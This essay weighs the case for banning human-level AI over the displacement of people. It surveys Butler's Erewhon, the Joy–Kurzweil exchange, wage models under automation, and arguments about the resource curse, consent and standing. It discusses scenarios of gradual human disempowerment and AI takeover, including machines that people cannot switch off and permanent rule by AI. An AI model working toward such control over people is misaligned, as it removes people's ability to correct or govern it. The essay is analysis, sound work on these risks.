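# Should human-level AI be forbidden because it would displace people? The case for a ban and the reply that it cannot be stopped

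## The argument for a ban and the replies to it

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as a skilled person. Some people argue that governments should ban building it because it would take people's place in work, in collective decisions and finally as the species that shapes the future. Their opponents reply that technology is already part of what humans are, that nobody can stop the research, or that a ban would only move it into secret military projects. The English writer Samuel Butler set out both sides of the dispute before computers existed, in *Erewhon*, an 1872 satirical novel about a country that has outlawed machines.

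### The dispute in Erewhon

Butler's narrator, a traveller, learns that centuries before his visit a single treatise persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy most of their machinery. He translates it over three chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*. Its writer fears none of the machines that exist in his time, but he does fear "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". The human body took millions of years to reach its present shape, while machines have changed enormously in a few hundred, and he sees no reason for this difference in speed to shrink. He therefore wants his countrymen to destroy the more advanced machines, though he admits they are harmless in themselves, and to forbid further progress.

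In the second chapter, *The Machines*, he considers the objection that people will always be in charge because they scrap any machine that fails to serve them. He answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Anyone who neglects to adopt better machines falls behind competitors who do, so everyone adopts them, and eventually nobody can manage without them. He thinks humanity would die out in six weeks if it lost every tool and the knowledge to make more. Because of this dependence, he cannot propose destroying everything, so he settles for the inventions of the last three hundred years, though he would have liked to include another two hundred.

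He also responds to people who accept his forecast but don't mind it, because they expect the machines to keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, well fed and better off than before. In the concluding part of *The Machines*, he more or less gives up arguing with them. He writes that he has nothing in common with such people, that he shrinks with horror from the idea that anything could surpass his race, and that he trusts most of his readers will feel the same.

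Only one writer makes a serious attempt to answer him. This second writer argues that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs" and that man is a "machinate mammal", an animal that keeps some of its limbs outside its body. On this view, a spade lengthens the digger's forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If this is right, machines extend people's reach and are not a rival species to worry about.

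The limb theory loses the debate, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the preceding 271 years. They settle on that figure after arguing for several years about whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars follow and are said to halve the population, and the opponents of machinery invent several new weapons during the fighting. The ban still holds centuries later, when antiquarians have worked out what the lost machines were for but nobody sane wants to bring them back.

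Butler had argued both sides himself. The novel grew out of *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he published in June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Writing as Cellarius, he argued that humans were creating their own successors and called for "war to the death" against every machine. Two years later, in *Lucubratio Ebria*, he wrote in the same paper that "a previous correspondent" had been wrong to treat machines as living rivals, and he offered the limb theory instead. He recalled in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* that this article became the reply in the novel.

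It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. When reviewers took the machine chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense, he denied it in the *Preface to Second Edition* and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". That description fits both arguments. One likens a steam engine to a young species and the other likens a train to a foot, but neither comparison can settle who would direct the machines or whether people could still do without them.

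### Joy and Kurzweil in 2000

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the argument in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn’t need us*, published in Wired. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, because the products of all three might copy themselves and because small groups could misuse them without rare materials or large facilities. He thought that growth in computing power could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that he might be helping to build "the technology that may replace our species". He thought defensive shields would be either unachievable or as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, his term for choosing not to develop the most dangerous technologies and not to pursue some of the knowledge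 behind them. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, answered that October in *Promise and Peril*. He shared the worry and had often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics. But he thought that giving up all technology was "neither desirable nor feasible". Giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was also "untenable", he thought, because many separate projects were converging on it and any nation that abandoned technological advance would be committing economic suicide. He did accept narrow prohibitions, for instance on machines that can replicate in a natural environment, and said that he and Joy differed over how narrow the prohibitions should be. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, had already called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish,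 the Future* (2000).

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Joy wrote about robots and Butler about steam engines, but the present dispute is about software. Human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do essentially all cognitive work to the standard of a skilled person, which is higher than the average person's and lower than the best expert's. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

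The distinction between human-level AI and superintelligence matters because they pose different threats. Human-level AI would be enough to put most office workers out of a job if it were cheap to run. The fear that humans will lose control of the future is mostly a fear of superintelligence. People who want to ban human-level AI usually do so because they expect superintelligence to follow quickly; Joy thought it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to one that makes improved copies of itself.

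Neither definition mentions consciousness. Joy's unease began with a conversation in which the philosopher John Searle told Kurzweil that people would never become robots or merge with them, because robots could not be conscious. Perhaps they can't, but a firm can replace its accountants with a program that feels nothing. Consciousness matters later in the argument, for the claim that a world run by machines would be good.

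As of December 2026, the most striking evidence of AI's progress is in mathematics. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed all of it. Williams's article includes the question of whether the result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The result shows great ability in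 one field, but it does not by itself show the breadth that the definition of human-level AI requires. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can tell a correct proof from a wrong one. Still, Joy's forecast of an intelligent robot by 2030 has about four years left, and it looks much less rash now than it did in 2000.

### The argument in four premises

Stated carefully, the case for a ban goes like this:

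1. Human-level AI would displace people.
2. That displacement would be bad enough to justify forbidding the AI that causes it.
3. Nothing milder than a ban would prevent it.
4. A ban can work, and it would not make matters worse.

If all four premises are true, governments should prohibit human-level AI. A prohibition here is a binding rule that forbids anyone from building a certain kind of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. The argument depends on every premise, so an opponent needs to refute only one.

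Premise 1 is a prediction, and "displace" covers several outcomes. Machines might take over paid work (economic displacement), collective decisions (political displacement), or humanity's role as the species that shapes the future (species displacement). Someone could reasonably think it close to certain that people will lose paid work but unlikely that they will lose that role, or the reverse. The rest of the argument must then address the outcome that person expects.

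Premise 2 is a comparative value judgement, because a ban would mean forgoing medicine and wealth. Kurzweil asked whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we are cancelling a whole line of treatments because someone might one day misuse the technology. He was talking about biotechnology, but the question also applies to AI. A supporter of the ban has to claim that displacement would be worse than the losses from stopping, or that people can have most of the benefits without human-level AI.

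Premise 3 rules out the alternatives to a ban. One is to let the machines compete and tax them to support everyone else. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a passage that Joy quotes, thought this might work "perhaps for a long while". Another is to build AI that reliably cares about people. *The Book of the Machines* rejects that idea and doubts that it would ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense. Supporters of a temporary ban need a much weaker version of this premise than supporters of a permanent one, because they only have to show that nothing milder would work yet.

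Premise 4 combines two separate claims: that governments could enforce a ban, and that an enforced ban would leave the world safer than no ban. Joy accepted the first. He called verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". The first claim could be true and the second false, as with the Erewhonians, who enforced their ban but lost half their population.

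### Which premise each reply denies

The reply from human identity has two versions. In Butler's, machines are limbs, so their growth is human growth and they displace nobody. This denies premise 1. The limb theory is plausible for a spade, because the digger decides where to dig. But human-level AI could make that decision too, so its defender has to explain why the AI would still be the digger's limb. Butler's limb theorist also classifies people by horsepower and remarks that only millionaires possess a full set of limbs. He thereby concedes, seemingly without noticing, that people who own many machines may displace people who own few, even if machines never displace humanity.

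In the other version, machines do take over, but they are humanity's continuation, so there is nothing to mourn. This contradicts premise 2. Joy heard a similar view when he took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer. Hillis told him that humans and robots would merge gradually and that people would get used to it. Hillis had said elsewhere that he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Joy answered that such robots "would in no sense be our children", a disagreement that does not depend on predictions about technology.

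The reply from inevitability denies the first half of premise 4. If someone will build human-level AI whatever anyone decides, a ban is futile. But this does not challenge the other three premises, and a person can believe both that human-level AI would be a catastrophe and that there is no way to prevent it. The reply therefore offers little reassurance, as Butler saw in 1863. He wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines* that if people say it is impossible to destroy the machines, this proves "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". He overstates the point, since people fail to stop many things, such as wars, because they do not agree with one another rather than because they are servants.

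The claim that human-level AI cannot be stopped is also hard to reconcile with the limb theory, because something that keeps growing after its owner has decided to stop it is not much like a limb. The best answer is probably that people control their own tools but nobody controls the total. That may well be true, but it makes the problem one of coordination between people, which is what supporters of a ban are proposing.

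The reply from secret military projects is that the second half of premise 4 is false. On this view, a ban does have effects, but they are bad, because careful researchers obey it and the work passes to people who answer to nobody. Those people are governments in this version and terrorists in Kurzweil's. Unlike the claim of inevitability, this objection is a matter of degree. A secret programme may be more reckless than an open one but also slower, because it has less money and fewer people, so the objection succeeds only if the added recklessness outweighs the lost speed.

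None of these replies addresses premise 3, on which Joy and Kurzweil disagreed most. Kurzweil wanted regulators, professional ethics and technical defences instead of broad bans, and he cited the response to computer viruses as evidence that this could work. Engineers had built what he called an "immune system" against viruses, and he estimated the remaining damage at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He granted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more vigorously to something that did. However, the defences against viruses improved through repeated attacks, each of which the network survived, and Joy feared a technology that might not allow a second attempt.

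## What it means for people to be displaced, and how it would happen

The first premise of the case for a ban is that human-level AI would displace people from paid work, from collective decisions or from their role as the species that shapes the future. People could lose their say in collective decisions to machines, or to rulers who no longer needed to listen to them. They could lose their role in shaping the future without dying out, living on in comfort with no more influence than horses have now.

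One kind of displacement can occur without the others. Pensioners have left paid work but still vote, while the subjects of an absolute monarch work but have no say in how they are governed. So anyone who expects machines to take people's jobs and then their place in the world has to explain how one leads to the other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that machines could push people out without rebelling. Even if they did what their owners asked, they could displace people simply by being more competitive at nearly everything.

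### The ceiling on wages

Suppose an accountant earns $60 an hour, and an AI system can produce the same output for the same price. If the cost of the AI then falls 13-fold a year, it will be about $4.60 an hour after one year and $0.36 after two. Employers would have no reason to pay a person more than that, and any who did would lose business to competitors. The cost of the AI therefore caps the accountant's wage, so after two years the accountant might keep the job, but for no more than about 36 cents an hour.

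The 13-fold figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in mathematics, the hard sciences and games such as chess. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This was a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at 13-fold a year, so the rate varies a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark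 and 3.23-fold on another. At the slowest of these rates, the accountant's ceiling would take a little over two years to fall to 4.60 dollars.

The more serious problem is that all these figures measure the cost of reaching a benchmark score, not of doing a job. An exam question is fully specified and has a known answer, whereas an accountant also has to find out what the client wants and notice when a figure looks wrong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes a November 2026 test in which the group gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. For a job like that there is no ceiling yet, because AI cannot produce the same output at any price. But the ceiling would appear as soon as a system met the standard, and if the system's cost then fell at roughly the benchmark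 rate, people in that job would have a year or two to adjust.

### Two models of wages after human-level AI

The accountant could look for other work, so the wage across the whole economy is what matters. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as many small tasks, ranked by how much compute, or processing power, a machine needs for each. In its model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time.

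The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. Automation therefore raises wages at first, because machines make some tasks plentiful and the tasks that only people can do become more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Eventually there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, and some of them have to do work that machines also do. Those workers can earn no more than a machine costs for the same work, and everyone else's wage drops to that level because any employer can hire them instead. This can happen well before machines can do everything.

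Investment pulls in the other direction, since more machines mean more demand for whatever machines cannot do. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulated several versions of it:

- If machines take over a small, constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, wages and output both rise indefinitely, with output growing at about 2% a year.
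- If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output ends up growing at 18% a year.
- If machines can do everything after five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves behind a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

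With the parameters they chose, a collapsed wage is a little over a third of the starting wage. Whether wages collapse at all depends largely on whether there is a most difficult task that people can do. For cognitive work, human-level AI would mean that there is, because by definition it can do every cognitive task that people can.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives the long-run wage directly. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, physical work included, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. The wage for a given skill then settles at

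W = A × C

where C is the compute a machine would need to replicate the worker's most compute-hungry task, and A is the extra output that the economy gets from one more unit of compute. In other words, an employer pays a person for the compute that the person saves. For work that the economy still leaves entirely to people, the wage is lower than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate the work. Both A and C settle at fixed values, so wages stop growing while the economy carries on. Labour's share of income is at most H / (Q + H), where H is the compute equivalent of all human work and Q is the compute in machines. As Q grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero.

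We can roughly estimate how far away this is. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a note that extends his work, puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second, or between ten thousand and a million brains. The world's eight billion people therefore had at least 8,000 times as much. If AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI recently measured, it would match the total for human brains in about nine years on the low estimate for the brain and about fourteen on the high one. These figures could easily be wrong in either direction. In particular, a machine may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

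Restrepo also concludes that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He asks the reader to imagine that some workers move to a zone without AI and produce things the old way. Markets have already arranged production efficiently, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it.

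The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks, and when wages collapse in their model, they fall to what workers could produce without machines. So wages never fall below the level of an economy without machines, but they can fall far below today's level, which depends on machines that workers mostly don't own. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would benefit from going from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research by Autor and Thompson, which found that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

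### Comparative advantage and Moravec's competition for resources

Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will be better at everything is Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or pack 20 parcels, while a person can write one report or pack ten parcels. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each parcel it packs, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report, so everyone gains if the AI writes the reports and the person packs the parcels.

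This is correct as long as machines are scarce. Once there are enough of them to write every report that anyone wants, the next machine packs parcels. The person then competes with it directly, and an hour of the person's time is worth half an hour of the machine's. If the machine costs 72 cents an hour, the person earns 36 cents. Restrepo makes the same point about trade between countries, where a large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative prices. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees people a wage above zero, but not necessarily one they can live on.

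Low wages would not matter much if prices fell just as fast. Cheap machine labour would lower many prices, but not those of things that labour cannot make more of. Moravec, the roboticist whom Joy quotes, based his argument on these things. He wrote that when a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies displaced almost all the marsupials of South America within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, superior robots would do the same to people. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond what people could afford. Robots could displace people this way without wishing them harm, just by outbidding them for land and electricity.

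Korinek and Suh's model supports part of this. When they added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of all income, wages no longer rose indefinitely even in the slow scenario. They peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years the economy had more labour than it needed. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails in this case, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete with everyone else for the same resources. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

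*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, quotes a forecast by Matthew Barnett. People, unlike machines, have to eat, so they have what Barnett calls a biologically imposed minimum wage. He guesses, without using a model, that there is a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. He describes himself as tentatively optimistic about the near term.

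The comparison with marsupials is weak in one respect, because the marsupials owned nothing. People own the land, the mines and the power stations, and if robotic industries bid up the price of these, the owners become rich. Restrepo notes that the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. Moravec's scenario would price out only the people who have nothing to sell but their labour, unless the owners shared the proceeds or a government made them.

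### Work that might stay with people

Some jobs might escape the ceiling because they are too difficult for machines. Moravec is also known for observing that things people do without effort, such as seeing and moving about, require enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics and logic require relatively little. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* applies this observation to Restrepo's economy. If the economy cannot do without certain physical tasks, and machines need a large enough amount of compute to do them, people keep those tasks for a long time and labour's share of income stays above zero. This is permanent if the supply of compute stops growing or if no amount of compute would let machines do the tasks.

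Human-level AI, by definition, covers only cognitive work, so plumbers might keep their jobs decades longer than accountants. But displaced accountants would retrain as plumbers, which would put pressure on plumbers' wages long before robots could do the work.

Cost also protects some work that machines can already do. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis by Svanberg and others of tasks that computer vision could take over. It found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. Epoch AI's figure for the price of benchmark scores, a 13-fold fall, is a cut of 92% a year. If the price of automating whole jobs fell that fast, people would remain cheaper for years rather than decades.

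Other jobs might survive because customers want a person. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Thompson and colleagues reply with the example of athletes, whose struggle audiences pay to see. They seem right about sport, but it is hard to say how much other work is like it. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society could reserve for people after machines had learned to do them. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, but it may become hard to defend human judges once machines are demonstrably fairer.

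Drago and Laine object that the problem is who would pay, not a lack of demand. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, they say, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Wealthy owners would still pay for human waiters and musicians, so some such jobs would survive, but there may not be enough of them for everyone else.

A government could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculated what would happen if it held automation to the pace that made wages grow fastest. In the 20-year scenario, it would have to start doing this in about the fourteenth year, and wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of what it could have produced. That is a problem for anyone who wants a ban only to protect wages, because the lost output would be enough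 to support every worker many times over. The case for a ban therefore depends on whether people without wages could secure a share of that output.

### Evidence from hiring, wages and labour's share

Drago and Laine expected the first signs to appear in hiring. In what they call pyramid replacement, a firm stops hiring juniors, then lays off the ones it has, and then replaces managers from the lowest level up as AI improves. In April 2025 they cited press reports that AI was already reducing the hiring of analysts and causing layoffs. Such reports are weak evidence because they show that a firm cut jobs, but not whether it would have cut them anyway, and executives may prefer crediting AI to admitting that they hired too many people. To isolate AI's effect, a researcher would need to follow similar workers, ideally within the same firms, and compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it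 cannot.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations of human-level AI, wages rise before they collapse, so healthy wages in 2025 or 2026 would be consistent with either a later collapse or no collapse.

Labour's share of income is a better indicator, because in Restrepo's model it falls towards zero even when total wages are rising. Kulveit and colleagues reported in January 2025 that the share in the United States had stayed around 60% for more than a century, a period that included the spread of electricity and computers. A large and lasting fall would therefore suggest that AI is unlike earlier technologies. But the share can also fall for other reasons, such as large firms facing less competition, and a year or two of low figures would not be enough to identify the cause. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking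 the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### From lost wages to lost influence

If machines produced nearly everything, the obvious response would be to tax their owners and pay everyone an income. Restrepo suggests doing this, and also treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. An economy growing at 18% a year would produce plenty to distribute. But people would come to depend on the government for income at a time when it no longer depended on them.

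Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also cannot function without people, which matters at least as much but is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to educate them. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. According to historical work that Kulveit and colleagues cite, the need for skilled workers and motivated armies encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights.

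If AI did the work, staffed the offices and guarded the streets, elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would lose much less than it would today. The paper adds that a basic income could make this worse. A government's need for taxes gives citizens leverage over it, and that leverage would be reversed if they lived on its payments. Thompson and colleagues, who are much less alarmed, also worry that the owners of AI companies could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power.

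Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people less well than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A ruler who can sell oil or minerals has little need of a healthy, educated population. Drago and Laine call the same incentive the "intelligence curse" when a country's income comes from AI. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells and the army, and because oil runs out.

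The resource curse is only a tendency, and Drago and Laine include counterexamples. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Yet child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote these figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue that rulers spend on welfare when they feel threatened. If they are right, an automated police force is more worrying than mass unemployment, because it would remove the threat.

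Norway is an even better counterexample. It has saved more than 300,000 dollars per inhabitant from its oil, and its people are among the best off in the world. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that countries that were relatively democratic beforehand generally escaped the political damage. Many rich countries would be in a similar position when human-level AI arrived. Pensioners are another encouraging example, because they do little paid work and still get a great deal from governments.

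But neither example is as extreme as the situation in the argument. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still needs its taxpayers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people. Still, the examples show that institutions can resist bad incentives for decades, so political displacement seems a less certain consequence of human-level AI than falling wages.

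Drago and Laine themselves reject the idea that the curse is inevitable. They propose that one sign it had started would be rich countries' budgets coming to look like Saudi Arabia's, with taxes on AI companies in place of oil revenue. Saudi Arabia gets 75% of its revenue from oil, while corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

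### How humanity could lose its place

People could also give up decisions voluntarily. The passage that troubled Joy most describes this happening. He found it in a book by Kurzweil, then learned that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but thought this piece of reasoning had some merit. In the passage, as society grows more complex and machines grow more intelligent, people let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Nobody hands power to the machines, and the machines do not seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running may be too complex for people to make. By then people cannot switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

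Each step is reasonable on its own, so it is hard to say where people should stop. A hospital that ignored a machine's more accurate diagnosis would be failing its patients. Still, people can follow a machine's advice and keep the ability to reject it. They depend completely on electricity, for example, but still decide what to use it for. The danger arises when people also rely on machines to evaluate the machines' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in government, where officials who wanted to review an AI system's decisions might need other AI systems to do it.

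Kaczynski also considered the possibility that people keep control of the machines. In that case, he expected that a tiny elite would control them and would not need anyone else. The elite might kill the rest, reduce the birth rate until they died out, or look after them like domestic animals. In this scenario, a few people displace most others politically, and humanity keeps its place as a species only in the sense that those few keep theirs.

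Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the final outcome. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy, most of which serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain food, energy or basic freedoms in an extremely productive world. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

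The step from the first degree to the second brings back Moravec's competition for resources. The best reply to Moravec was that people own the land and would profit from its rising price, but this holds only as long as courts and police uphold their legal right to it. People who had lost their influence over the government could lose their property too, which would put them in the marsupials' position. Species displacement therefore requires political displacement first. With secure property and a working democracy, people could live on rents and dividends indefinitely, however low wages fell.

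Because the process would take years, people might notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the usual ways of correcting such a problem would weaken together. Voters might want to restrain the companies, but the companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and voters. Any country that restrained its own companies might also fall behind its rivals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Each stage requires cheaper and more capable machines than the one before. If progress stopped after accountants had lost their jobs but before governments could do without soldiers, economic displacement would not have to lead to the other two.

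## Whether displacement is bad enough to justify a ban

The second premise of the case for a ban is that displacement would be bad enough to justify giving up whatever else human-level AI would bring. Some people who expect machines to take over deny this. Those who accept it object to displacement for four main reasons: it could hurt or kill people now alive, it could end human self-government, it could leave people without purpose or standing, and nobody has asked the people it would affect. If machines took over and kept everyone comfortable, nobody would be hurt, but people would still have lost their self-government, possibly without agreeing to it.

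### Harm to people now alive

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible if AI killed all humans. Even most philosophers who think the world would be better without humans oppose killing them. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how likely that is. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, notes that the head of alignment at Anthropic, whose job is to make the company's AI act as people intend, has put the chance of human extinction above 10%. But if people made the risk negligible and shared the wealth so that nobody went hungry, this objection would disappear.

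The death of everyone alive is also different from the end of humanity. If everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would die out in about 120 years without anyone being killed. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with that because it would harm nobody, but Henry Sidgwick thought it would be the greatest crime imaginable. Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent everything that later generations might have done and enjoyed.

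Parfit's argument could weaken the case for a ban, though it seems to strengthen it. If what matters is that the future contains good lives, perhaps machines could live them. Someone who believed that could agree with Parfit and still accept the end of humanity.

### The well-kept animal

The treatise in *Erewhon* expresses horror at people who were content to be kept like horses or dogs, but gives no argument against their view. Their example is useful because it removes the harm, leaving the question of whether anything would still be wrong if machines looked after everyone well forever.

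One problem is that the comfort depends on the keeper. A dog has no remedy if its owner becomes less kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

The comparison with dogs also has a nastier implication, because people bred dogs for traits that suited their owners. Dogs are content with their lives partly because people let the contented ones breed for thousands of years. Machines that kept humans for long enough could do the same, and then the humans' contentment would be no evidence that the arrangement had been good for them.

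On the other hand, most people already have very little say. One vote in a country of fifty million almost never decides anything, and a parent whose child had leukaemia would probably give up their vote for a cure without much thought. But that parent would leave the decisions with other people, who have to justify themselves to one another and can lose the next election. People can also govern themselves by delegating, as when they hire an accountant, but they probably could not take power back from something much stronger than they are. That permanence seems more objectionable than having a machine in charge.

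Some people who build AI expect this arrangement. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company. The employee said that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. He is surely right about that, but he left out the option of not building the AI because he thought nobody could stop it. His comparison is therefore little help in deciding whether to ban such AI, unless it really is inevitable.

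### Purpose and standing

Many people would mind losing their work even if they kept the income. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo reports that 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure.

People are not always good at predicting what would make them unhappy, though. People have kept playing chess since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, so an activity can still be worthwhile after machines become better at it. Losing their work to machines would be harder on nurses and cancer researchers, who want to be useful. But it would be perverse to leave patients ill so that doctors could feel needed, and loss of purpose alone seems too weak a reason for a ban.

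Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a stronger objection. He thought it was wrong to give a computer any role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people, however well it performed. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished what computers can do from what they ought to do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene.

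If Weizenbaum was right, a machine's competence does not settle whether it should have the job. But this is an argument against certain uses of AI, and a country could build human-level AI and keep it out of the courtroom. Weizenbaum also objected to uses with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless they met a pressing need that nothing else could readily meet. This objection comes much closer to supporting a ban. Human-level AI would almost certainly have such side effects, so by his test, whether to build it depends on how badly people need it.

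Whether people would lose standing depends on what gave it to them. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to calling AI "superhuman". At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who warns about losing control of such systems, how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection becomes superhuman just by solving problems faster. If she is right that people's worth never came from solving problems, they would not lose it when machines solve problems better, though they could still lose their salaries and influence.

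### Consent

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that if he weren't involved in AI, he would want to know why the people developing it got to decide what happened to him. Torres (2026) quotes the remark at the top of *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, an essay arguing that almost nobody wants AI to take over. In an interview that Teslo describes, Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, said he expected nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable. He thought people should be angry with him, but he did not expect to meet them.

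Torres exaggerates in estimating that virtually all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want AI to take over. In the Blue Rose survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. These are clear majorities, but the survey covered only one country, and about two in five respondents did not reject the AI-run world.

People rarely get to consent to new technology, and requiring everyone's agreement would prevent all invention. Electricity was introduced without a referendum, but people could still change the rules about it afterwards. A permanent handover of decisions to AI would remove the means of correcting it, so it seems reasonable to require more than a lack of objection beforehand, such as a clear and lasting majority in favour.

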